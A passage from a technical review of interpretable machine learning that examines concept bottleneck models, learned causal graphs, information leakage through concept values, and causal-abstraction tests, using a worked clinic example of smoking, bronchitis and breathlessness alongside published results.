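The clinic data support this explanation. With smoking as the only concept, the ceiling calculated from the clinic's published probabilities is about 62%, and predicting "not breathless" for everyone would be right about 56% of the time. The linear flat model did no better than that guess, and the stochastic model came very close to the ceiling. The embedding model and C²BM were eight or nine points above the ceiling, so they must have used information about the patient other than whether she smoked.

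With all the concepts available, the highest possible accuracy for the clinic is about 85%, but every model scored about 71%. The team had made the inputs half random noise, which limited the opaque model as much as the others.

Dominici and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the concepts and the target. Their model with a learned graph was 0.1 points below the opaque model on drawn shapes, 1.3 on faces, 1.5 on a standard collection of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 1.9 on a small synthetic dataset. The ordinary flat model was 2.7 points behind on the small photographs, but it beat the graph model on the other three datasets. The differences are modest, though several exceed the one point the team gives as an example of competitive performance.

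Averaging also makes a loss on the target hard to see. The face data had 12 variables, so a six-point drop on the target alone would lower the average by only half a point.

### Why equal accuracy does not validate a graph

De Felice's team also trained C²BM with the true graph for each simulated network and found about the same accuracy as with the learned graph. On Insurance, both versions scored 66.4%, even though 18 arrows in the learned graph were wrong. The team presents the similar scores as evidence that the learned graphs are good and that the method is robust.

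Their other experiments support only the second conclusion. They randomly reversed, added or removed arrows, then retrained the model and measured its accuracy on the target:

| Network | 5% of arrows altered | 40% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.8% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| Sachs | 65.1% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| Insurance | 67.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Alarm | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Hailfinder | 74.0% | 72.3% | 72.4% |

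Changing every arrow in the graph lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. If a scrambled graph predicts almost as well as a nearly intact one, matching the true graph's accuracy is not evidence that a learned graph's arrows are right.

The team proves that this robustness follows from the design, because C²BM can approximate any function from the input to the target, whatever the graph. Suppose the only arrow into breathlessness comes from smoking, and a patient's smoking score is −2. The model computes the arrow's weight from her record. A weight of −1.5 gives a breathlessness score of +3, and a weight of +1.5 gives −3. Unless the smoking score is exactly 0, any breathlessness score can be produced by some weight. The graph therefore places almost no limit on the predictions, which is why it reduces accuracy so little.

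In another example, from Dominici and colleagues, the rules for generating pictures of drawn shapes made an object's size depend on its shape and horizontal position. A causal search recovered this correctly, but the graph that the model learned for itself had an arrow from size to shape. The version with the correct graph scored 99.40%, slightly below the 99.44% for the version with the wrong one.

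Limiting the model to the concept values would not solve the problem. In the running example, a graph with both arrows reversed fits the data as well as the true one. A predictor that uses the reversed graph would still learn that 80% of people with bronchitis are breathless and reach 85.5% accuracy. The error would appear only when somebody intervened or conditions changed.

### When a correct graph should help

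A correct graph can help when the sample is small. Suppose a clinic has ten yes-or-no concepts and records for 100 patients. The concepts can combine in 1,024 ways, so most combinations never occur in the records. If the graph shows that only two of the concepts directly cause breathlessness, there are four combinations to learn about, with an average of 25 patients each. The benefit would be smaller for a linear model, which has only one weight to learn per concept. The graph also doesn't make it easier to learn to read the x-rays.

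When De Felice's team reduced the number of examples, they counted the extra wrong arrows but did not report the accuracy of the predictions. Their pipeline produces its worst graphs from small samples, where a good graph should be most useful. A clinic with few patients would therefore need a graph from experts or earlier research.

The other case is a change of setting. Suppose the target is now bronchitis, and a model can predict it either from its cause, smoking, or from its effect, breathlessness. The clinic then introduces a drug that lowers the rate of breathlessness among bronchitis patients from 80% to 20%:

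| Bronchitis predicted from | Accuracy before the drug | Accuracy after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 65% | 65% |
| Breathlessness | 85.5% | 58.5% |

The prediction from the cause stays accurate after the change because the drug does not affect how smoking leads to bronchitis. But if, for example, air pollution gave more non-smokers bronchitis, the prediction from smoking would get worse too.

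The table also shows that using only causes can reduce accuracy. C²BM keeps only the variables that lead to the target, so here it would drop breathlessness, and the accuracy ceiling for the remaining concept would be 20.5 points lower. Doctors usually diagnose a disease from its symptoms, which are effects, so this restriction could be serious in practice. A program could instead apply Bayes' rule to the full graph to infer the disease from its symptoms, but the drug could then make its predictions less accurate unless someone updated the graph's probabilities.

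There is little evidence that a correct graph improves predictions on shifted data without human help. In the test with coloured digits, C²BM's correct graph helped only after the researchers supplied the true digits. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that the network that reads the input may fail on unfamiliar data, which can make the calculation along the graph fail too. Chen and Zhao's results on shifted data are more encouraging. To isolate the graph's contribution, researchers would need to train the same model with a correct graph, a scrambled graph and a flat one, then compare the three versions' predictions on shifted data without human corrections.

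## How information gets round the named variables

A bottleneck model sometimes predicts the target more accurately than the true values of its concepts would allow. In the clothing test with the incomplete list, a predictor that received only the true values could not exceed 60% accuracy, but Kalampalikis and colleagues measured 91.2% for an ordinary flat bottleneck and 92.0% for a C²BM. The extra information can travel in the exact decimals of the concept values. It can also bypass them through a side channel or through weights the model computes from the input.

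### How a correct answer can reveal the target

Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries information about the target, or about other concepts, beyond what its name covers. Suppose 200 patients all have bronchitis and half of them will become breathless. A model's output for "bronchitis" is 0.95 for the 100 who will become breathless and 0.85 for the other 100. Both values round to "yes", so the model is right about bronchitis every time. But a predictor that answers "breathless" whenever the value is above 0.9 is also right every time, even though having bronchitis does not distinguish the two groups.

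The harm appears when a doctor examines the patients, confirms that they all have bronchitis and enters 1 for each of them. Every value is now above 0.9, so the model predicts breathlessness for everyone and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the doctor entered only true information.

Training can produce this pattern because it lowers the total error. Builders who train both parts of the model together minimise

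λ × concept error + target error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With the usual logarithmic error, an output of 0.95 for every patient gives a concept error of 0.051. Lowering half of the outputs to 0.85 raises it to 0.107. In return, the target error falls from 0.693, the error of a coin flip, to almost nothing. The leak therefore pays unless λ is above about 12. Even then, the model could use 0.99 and 0.98 instead, which would cost about a tenth as much.

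*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in practice. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the models often learned the target badly or leaked more.

They also give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover. If the value for "tumour grade" comes to encode the spread as well, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes the model's information about the spread.

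The extra information can also concern another concept. If "bronchitis" had the value 0.95 for smokers and 0.85 for non-smokers, an auditor who changed "smoker" to test its influence would leave some information about smoking in the "bronchitis" value.

### Measuring leakage

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the target *y* once the true concepts *c* are known:

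I(*y*; ĉ | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | ĉ, *c*)

Among the 200 patients, someone with bronchitis has an even chance of being breathless, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The decimals remove all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no target.

To estimate this quantity, researchers train one classifier to predict the target from the true concepts and another from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. Makonnen's team tested the method on simulated data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the real leakage, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

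Parisini and colleagues use two scores that compare predicted concepts with true ones. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the target, as a share of the target's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; *y*) − I(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / H(*y*))

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(H(*c*ᵢ)H(*c*ⱼ)))

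Among the 200 patients, the true value of bronchitis carries no information about the target and the predicted value carries 1 bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum.

The subtraction in CTL can hide leakage. In the running example, true bronchitis status carries 0.40 bits about breathlessness. Suppose a model detects bronchitis badly, but its value for "bronchitis" also carries 0.40 bits about breathlessness, taken from the patient's oxygen readings. CTL would be 0 because the two amounts cancel. The conditional measure would detect the leak because it measures what the predicted value tells us about breathlessness beyond what the true value does.

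Kalampalikis's team use a simpler measure, the accuracy above the ceiling:

Λ = max(0, model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts)

For the flat model on the clothing images, Λ is 31.2 percentage points. Calculating Λ doesn't require estimating information, but Λ can't detect leakage when the concept list is complete. On the bird photographs, for example, the ceiling is 100%, so Λ is 0 however much a model leaks. The team also exempt models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed the ceiling.

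All these measures treat the annotations as correct. If annotators missed mild cases of bronchitis and a model detected them, the model's values for "bronchitis" would contain information that the annotations lack. The measures could count this information as leakage, even though the name "bronchitis" covers mild cases.

### What the experiments found

Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Parisini's team trained two bottlenecks on the same simulated tabular data. The models' concept accuracies were 99.3% and 99.5%, and their target accuracies were 99.0% and 99.1%. The team then replaced every concept estimate with its true value and compared each model with a predictor trained on true values from the start. One model matched that predictor, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. In a similar pair trained on drawn shapes, the gap was 67 points.

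Across eight datasets and settings, CTL correlated with this loss at between 0.49 and 0.84. It is therefore a useful warning, but a rough one where the correlation is near 0.49.

A model that leaks can also keep its accuracy when someone corrects it. In an embedding model, a correction swaps one vector for another, and both can contain extra information from the input. Parisini's team point out that an embedding model with more leakage may even respond better to corrections. These vectors also help explain why the embedding model stayed accurate when De Felice and colleagues removed most of the concepts.

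Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which the correct answers are known. It consists of pictures of fictional robots, and a rule assigns each robot to one of two types from its body parts. The team computed CTL and ICL for four designs. In a separate test, they replaced uncertain concept values with the yes or no that each value rounded to, which changed none of the model's answers about the concepts:

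| Design | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after rounding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, and the last column covers only the robots whose values the team replaced.

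The energy-based model has almost no leakage by either score, yet until someone makes a correction, it predicts the robot's type from an encoding of the image rather than from its concepts. CTL and ICL are calculated from the concept values, so they cannot detect information that bypasses them. By contrast, the ordinary model's concept values contain some extra information, but rounding them did not reduce accuracy, probably because its predictor was trained on true yes-or-no values.

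A loss after rounding does not by itself prove leakage, because rounding 0.55 to "yes" also discards genuine uncertainty. Comparing rounded values with true ones is more informative. When the concepts were the ones in the robots' rule, the embedding model lost 16 points with its own rounded values and gained 18 with the true values. When a language model wrote the concepts and CLIP annotated them, a label-free bottleneck lost 7.8 points with either rounded or true values, which suggests that the predictor had been using the decimals.

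The same thing happened on real images. For 25 species of bird, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a label-free bottleneck from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird figures come from one run. On photographs of skin lesions, correcting up to two concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 73.6% for the bottleneck trained on clinicians' annotations and lowered it from 69.7% to 60.0% for the label-free one. Choosing between these models by initial accuracy would favour the label-free one in both cases.

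### How far a graph limits the prediction

In a C²BM, information can bypass the concept values through the weights on the arrows, which is why the model can approximate any function from the input to the target, whatever the graph. De Felice's team prove this by working down the graph from the top:

1. A neural network reads each variable without parents from the input, so that variable can be any function of the input.
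2. A variable with one parent equals the parent's value times a weight. Another network produces the weight from the input, so the product can also be any function of the input.
3. For a variable with several parents, the model can set all but one of the weights to zero, which returns it to the previous case.
4. The same argument applies to each later variable until it reaches the target.

The concept values can still match their annotations perfectly. In the running example, bronchitis status carries 0.40 bits about breathlessness and leaves 0.58 bits of uncertainty. A strict bottleneck with bronchitis as its only concept cannot remove that uncertainty, but the weights of a C²BM can if the patient's record contains the information. The weights could then carry more information about breathlessness than the variable named "bronchitis" does.

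This can make the model's answers to what-if questions wrong. In the simplified version of the model, each variable has a single score, positive for "present" and negative for "absent". In the example, 9% of people have bronchitis but are not breathless, and 5.5% are breathless without bronchitis. To predict breathlessness correctly for these people, the model needs a negative weight on the arrow from bronchitis to breathlessness. If a doctor sets bronchitis to "absent" for someone in the 9%, the model predicts that curing her will make her breathless. A model with perfect accuracy would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for 14.5% of people, the same share that a strict bottleneck would misclassify.

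De Felice's team replaces some concept estimates with true values during training, but this would not prevent the problem, because a patient's true concept values and true outcome come from the same record and the negative weight fits them.

The graph limits which variables a change can affect. Once someone fixes all the target's direct causes, changing an earlier variable has no effect on the target, as in the hiring experiment. But the graph does not limit the prediction for a patient whose values nobody changes, and the strength and direction of each arrow's effect depend on the input.

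CTL and ICL could miss this route too, since the concept values can be free of leakage while the weights carry all the other information. A more direct check is to find two patients with identical concept values and compare the model's predictions for them. A strict bottleneck must give both patients the same prediction, but a C²BM can give one a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1.

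Removing arrows is more effective if the target depends only on the concept values. Kalampalikis's team tested this by switching off the side channel in CREAM, their design for following a given graph. When every concept could influence every class of clothing, accuracy was 90.3%, far above the 60% ceiling. When they allowed only the arrows in the graph, it fell to 57.3%. This is probably because the first version could encode "T-shirt" in the values of unrelated concepts such as "shoes", while the second could use only "tops". Removing arrows can still fail, however, because the decimals of a single value can separate several classes.

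### Remedies and their costs

**Yes-or-no concepts.** The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. For the 200 patients, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. Rounding removes the leak and the accuracy that depended on it, which explains why models with rounded concepts stayed under the ceiling on the incomplete clothing list.

Rounding also discards uncertainty that affects the prediction. Breathlessness might have an 80% chance with bronchitis and a 10% chance without it. If a model gives a patient a 51% chance of bronchitis, the chance of breathlessness should be 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 46%. Rounding bronchitis to "yes" first makes it 80%.

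Concepts rounded to yes or no can still leak information, though Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the leakage weaker. Suppose a model predicts breathlessness and has an unrelated concept, "rash". If joint training rewards it, the model can give the wrong value for "rash" in a few patients who will be breathless, and the predictor can learn to use those errors. Parisini's team count models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage, but they also train the concept part separately, so it isn't rewarded for these errors. Rounding is therefore safer when the concept part is trained separately.

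**A minimal bottleneck.** Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous values but add a training penalty for any information beyond the concept. Formally, they minimise I(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information about the input *X* that remains in the concept's internal value *Z*ⱼ once the true concept *C*ⱼ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the value towards +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent":

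penalty = γ × (value − target value)²

where γ sets how strict the bottleneck is. On this scale, the outputs 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to 2.94 and 1.73. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.003 and 1.6, so the second value is far more expensive. The model also adds random noise to the values, which makes small differences hard to use.

To measure what remained, the team hid some features that help to predict the target, then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those features the concept values removed beyond what the true concepts did. The table compares an ordinary flat bottleneck with the strictest version of the new design:

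| Images | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, strict | Target accuracy, ordinary | Target accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Drawn shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

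Almudévar's team argue that the lower accuracy is not a flaw, because the predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. The first two rows support this argument. Models with yes-or-no concepts scored about 24% and 30% on the same images, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. The argument is weaker for the small photographs, where the strict version lost 3.3 points and removed almost none of the hidden information. The team acknowledge that it is difficult to remove all of this information when the images are varied.

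A low leakage estimate can also be misleading. With a mild penalty on the drawn shapes, the hidden information fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. A slightly stronger penalty reduced accuracy to 32%. The values in the mild version must still have contained nearly everything the model needed to identify the target, though little about the features the team had hidden. In a real application, a builder would not have annotations for the missing features, so could not make this estimate. Almudévar's team suggest choosing γ with other scores that need only the annotated concepts.

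**A declared side channel.** Builders can also accept that the concept list is incomplete and give the remaining information its own route. CREAM's side channel raised accuracy with the incomplete list of clothing concepts from 57.1% to 92.4%. The channel's output varied most for classes the concepts can't separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and hardly changed for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify. This suggests that the channel mainly filled gaps in the list.

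A user can switch the channel off and see what the concepts predict on their own. If a patient's predicted chance of breathlessness is 80% without the channel and 30% with it, the doctor knows that something unnamed lowered the estimate, but not what it was.

A model with a declared side channel can still leak information through its concept values, so builders should also measure its accuracy with the channel off. If that accuracy is still above the ceiling, the concept values are leaking.

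### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because concept lists are usually incomplete and people will not use a model that predicts badly. He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part C̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual *R*ᵢ that does not. *R* is all the residuals together, and the subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*.

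- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residuals keep everything the input reveals about the target beyond the concepts.
- **Localization:** I(*Y*; C̄ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ). Whatever a concept adds about the target is in the part that a correction changes.

The training objective also includes the model's error on the target when every concept has its true value. Training on this term makes the predictor learn to combine correct concepts with the residual information.

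He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, plus 500 unnamed units that could carry any information. The model identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the first model's concepts improved its accuracy further, so leakage does not always make corrections useless.

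He also compared which inputs mattered most to each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for a species, about as many as two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra training term, they shared 2.0. He takes the 4.3 overlap as a strong sign that the leaky model uses the concepts in a similar way. But comparing only the five largest weights can miss the combined effect of hundreds of small ones. If five concepts have weights of 2 and 500 unnamed units have weights of 0.05, the concepts can contribute up to 10 to the score and the units up to 25. Together, the unnamed units in his model must matter a great deal, since its accuracy was 26 points higher.

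Espinosa Zarlenga answers the complaint that users cannot reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning by arguing that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of variables cannot fully explain its predictions either. An incomplete list does leave the outcome partly unexplained, but in a non-leaky model the values of the listed variables still fully determine the prediction. For example, a strict bottleneck whose only variable is bronchitis may often be wrong about breathlessness, but its predictions depend only on its value for bronchitis. In a leaky model, two patients with the same named values can get different predictions for reasons that no name covers.

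His defence is also much stronger for corrections than for what-if questions. Suppose that only people with severe bronchitis become breathless, and that one unnamed unit is "on" for exactly those patients. Two rules predict the target perfectly:

- The patient is breathless if the unit is on.
- The patient is breathless if the unit is on and bronchitis is present.

The extra training term is zero for both rules, because a patient's true concept values never conflict with the unit. But if a doctor sets bronchitis to "absent" to see what a cure would do, the first rule still predicts breathlessness and the second does not. This leakage is not benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, since the unit makes the concept's value redundant, but the training term does not penalize it. He suggests that neural networks will tend to meet the localization condition because they are biased towards simple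 solutions, but in this case the simpler rule is the first one, which ignores bronchitis.

Espinosa Zarlenga leaves aside the risks from shortcuts and changes of setting, which he considers legitimate concerns about neural networks in general. They matter here because leaked information may not carry over to new cases. In one version of the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from both the training data and the concept list. A probe trained on robots with these unfamiliar feet could recover the feet's shape from the embedding model's vectors 99% of the time. Probes trained on familiar feet recovered it only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The model was about 90% accurate on robots with familiar feet and between 71% and 83% accurate on robots with unfamiliar feet. With this concept list, none of the four designs beat the opaque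 model, even with perfect corrections.

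## Whether the graph shows how the model reached its prediction

Suppose a hospital's software displays smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness beside a prediction. The diagram could describe what causes breathlessness in patients or how the model computed its prediction, and either description can be accurate while the other is not.

If the model predicts breathlessness from oxygen readings and ignores everything else, the diagram correctly describes patients but not how the model makes its prediction. A doctor who changes "bronchitis" from yes to no will see no change in the prediction.

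Suppose an insurer uses a model to predict who smokes, and the model estimates bronchitis from breathlessness and smoking from bronchitis. The diagram breathlessness → bronchitis → smoking describes this calculation accurately. For a breathless applicant, the model gives an 87% chance of bronchitis and a 63% chance of smoking, and both figures are correct if half the population smokes. Setting bronchitis to "absent" in the model lowers the chance of smoking to 36%, as the diagram implies, but curing the applicant's bronchitis would not change whether she smokes.

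Testing a claim about patients requires a treatment, while testing a claim about the model requires changing the model or its input. Researchers must also decide which change to the graph's variables that corresponds to. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) distinguishes actions in the world, the causal model, and the interpretation that links them. If a researcher deletes the word "bronchitis" from a patient's notes and the prediction barely changes, the graph may be wrong. Alternatively, the deletion may not be equivalent to setting bronchitis to "absent", because a prescription later in the notes still indicates the disease.

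The graph in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* is designed to describe how concepts affect one another in the world. The concepts cause the data, and the data cause the model's prediction. An arrow from smoking to bronchitis represents an effect of smoking on bronchitis, not a step inside the model.

### Graphs fitted to a finished model

Builders who want a graph of the model itself can design the model around one, as De Felice and colleagues did, or fit a graph to an existing model. A built-in graph limits how the model can respond when someone changes a concept, whereas a fitted graph is only a hypothesis about the model. But fitting a graph doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it works on models that nobody can retrain.

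Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, fit graphs to image classifiers. They take images that people have annotated with readable features, add the classifier's prediction as one more variable, and run a causal search. The only fixed rule is that the prediction can't cause the features. The search allows for hidden common causes, so a feature can have three kinds of link to the prediction:

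- → means that the feature is a cause of the prediction.
- ↔ means that the two share an unmeasured common cause.
- o→ means that the feature is a cause, or that there is a hidden common cause, or both.

Suppose a hospital x-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that stamps a mark on the image, and the classifier uses the mark to predict pneumonia. Fluid in the lungs will then correlate with the prediction without affecting it. If nobody has annotated the mark or how sick the patients are, the search should not return a plain arrow from fluid to prediction. Sani and colleagues present the whole graph as a deliberately coarse approximation, because the classifier computes its prediction from pixels.

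Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, extend the idea to language models that classify text. Here there are no annotations to start from, and the model under study does most of the work:

1. The model classifies every text, and its answers become the target.
2. It reads small batches with equal numbers from each class and proposes concepts that set the classes apart. It then annotates every text with the classes that each concept supports. In one patient's description, "headache" might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. The program drops concepts that rarely favour some classes over others.
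3. The model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time.
4. A search algorithm draws a graph from the annotations of the rewritten texts.

Rewriting the texts produces combinations of concepts that the originals lack. For example, one patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light. The program picks the concept "sensitivity to light" and asks the model to make it support migraine less without changing anything else, so the model might write that the headache began this morning and leave out the light. The program then annotates the new text and keeps it only if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others did. If the rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each chain of rewrites runs for 11 rounds, and every round goes through all the concepts.

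The search algorithm allows loops, because a language model's concepts may influence one another in both directions, but it allows no arrows out of the prediction. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the concepts. Leakage casts doubt on the same assumption for built-in bottlenecks. If the model classifies partly by writing style and no concept covers style, the graph will omit that influence.

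There is no true graph to compare the results with, so the team checked whether the graph's direct causes of the answer could predict the answer. They fitted a simple classifier to those concepts, and others to every set of concepts that left out at least one of them. Each cell gives the accuracy with the direct causes, then the average for the other sets:

| Model | Diagnosis (3 diseases) | Film reviews (2 classes) | Choosing the better reply (2 classes) |
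|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67%, 61% | 80%, 77% | 79%, 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67%, 59% | 84%, 78% | 83%, 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63%, 56% | 80%, 75% | 64%, 62% |

The averages are easy to beat because they include very small sets of concepts, so the rankings are better evidence. The direct causes were among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of the runs, depending on the model and task, compared with about 12% by chance. Still, the diagnosis graphs fail to predict at least a third of the models' answers, so they are far from a full account of how the models reach them. A more flexible classifier might predict more of the answers.

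The annotations also make the model's answer easier to predict, because they come from the same model and an annotation such as "headache supports migraine" is already a partial judgement about the diagnosis. Predicting the answer from them may therefore show only that the model is consistent across prompts. The rewritten texts would allow a sharper test. If the graph has an arrow to the answer from sensitivity to light but none from fever, rewriting the mention of light sensitivity should change the answer more often than rewriting the mention of fever.

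The three models found similar concepts in the synthetic patient descriptions, but their graphs differed. On film reviews, the concepts differed too. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason differently. But they ran the concept search only once and acknowledge that grouping the texts differently might have produced other concepts, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also did not test longer chains of arrows.

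### CCW-Net: training concepts to carry the effect

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach between the two. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) freezes the inner layers of an existing network and replaces the last step with a layer of concepts and a new output stage. It has no arrows between concepts, so it is a flat bottleneck. Each concept is a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction indicates how it appears in this case. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the output. Any explanation applies only to the new output stage, because the original network may have used the same layers differently.

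Let *h*(0) be the output with every concept at zero, and Δⱼ the change when concept *j* alone takes its actual value. Besides accuracy on the task and the concepts, training rewards four properties:

- **Sufficiency:** *h*(0) plus the Δⱼ of the present concepts equals the correct output.
- **Independence:** the Δⱼ of all the concepts add up to the total change from *h*(0).
- **Necessity:** if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one for "present" leaves the output unchanged.
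- **Presence (optional):** each present concept contributes at least an equal share of the total.

Suppose the output is 0 with no concepts and 1 for a patient who smokes and has bronchitis. Contributions of 0.4 from smoking and 0.6 from bronchitis satisfy sufficiency and independence. The presence term would still push smoking's contribution up to 0.5, whether or not smoking matters as much as bronchitis. Training the model to fit a tidy explanation is legitimate if the model stays accurate, but the contributions then partly reflect the builders' choices.

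The necessity term is a problem for a model that people are supposed to correct. If the model misses a case of bronchitis and a doctor switches the concept to "present", the output may not change, because training has discouraged such changes in cases that look like this one.

To measure the result on two control tasks, the team compared situations that differ in one concept and calculated how much of the change in output passed through each of the others. Concepts that are absent throughout should carry none of it. On birds, they set each concept to "absent" in turn and recorded how far the output moved. The table shows the share of the effect that present concepts carried:

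| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the four terms | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier design is Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck for the bird task and a model called CW-Net for the other tasks. CW-Net identified the concepts with at least 90% accuracy, yet its shares are those expected if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, present or not. CCW-Net's advantage comes mostly from its architecture and less from the four training terms. On the driving task, CCW-Net's error was far higher than CW-Net's (0.042 against 0.0015), although both drove the course successfully.

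Incorrect annotations reduced the share more than missing ones did. In the ablation runs on the aircraft task, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% when 10% of the concept annotations were corrupted, while concept accuracy hardly changed. Annotating only 10% of the data lowered the share by four points.

A high share does not establish that the named concept produces the effect, because the concept's vector (16 numbers in the aircraft task) can also carry other information. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to effects within the model and leave effects in the real world to future work.

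### Testing a variable by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a way to check a hypothesis about how an ordinary network computes its answer. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third.

If the network is given 1, 3 and 5, the stored result should be 4 and the output 9. If it is given 4, 5 and 6, the stored result should be 9 and the output 15. Researchers guess which part of the network holds the stored result, copy that part's state from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the guess is right, the network now adds 9 and 5 and outputs 14. A network that adds the last two numbers first would also get every sum right, but none of its states would pass this test.

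The swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the expected output is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the clinic example, researchers would copy the supposed "bronchitis" state from a patient with the disease into the run for a patient without it. The predicted chance of breathlessness should then rise from 10% to 80%. Researchers can also train a network on such swaps to give it the structure they want.

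Average accuracy doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis fails on. At 80%, the network could be following the graph for most patients and doing something else for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by how they respond to swaps and finds subsets on which a hypothesis is nearly perfect, even if it is inaccurate overall.

The bigger difficulty is finding the variable in the network. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers learn a mapping that converts a layer's state into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In its experiments, the learned mappings matched an algorithm to untrained language models with 100% accuracy, even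 though none of the models could do the task, so the mapping, rather than the model, produced the match.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the mapping to simple linear ones removes that result but not the whole problem. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is +1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second determines the prediction, which is "breathless" if the number is positive. The layer's state is (1, −0.5) for a smoker and (−1, −0.5) for a non-smoker, so the network predicts "not breathless" for both.

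A search for the smoking variable could identify it with the sum of the two numbers. The smoker's sum is 0.5 and the non-smoker's is −1.5. Copying the smoker's sum into the non-smoker's run, while keeping the difference between the two numbers at −0.5, gives the state (0, 0.5). The deciding number is now positive, so the prediction flips. The swap makes smoking look like a cause of the prediction, although the network never uses smoking.

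The team found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. A swap involving two directions appeared to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers, but deleting those directions lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not normally rely on them to add, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

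*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists some partial safeguards: requiring different variables to use separate parts of the system, penalising mappings that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once.

### What a built-in graph leaves out

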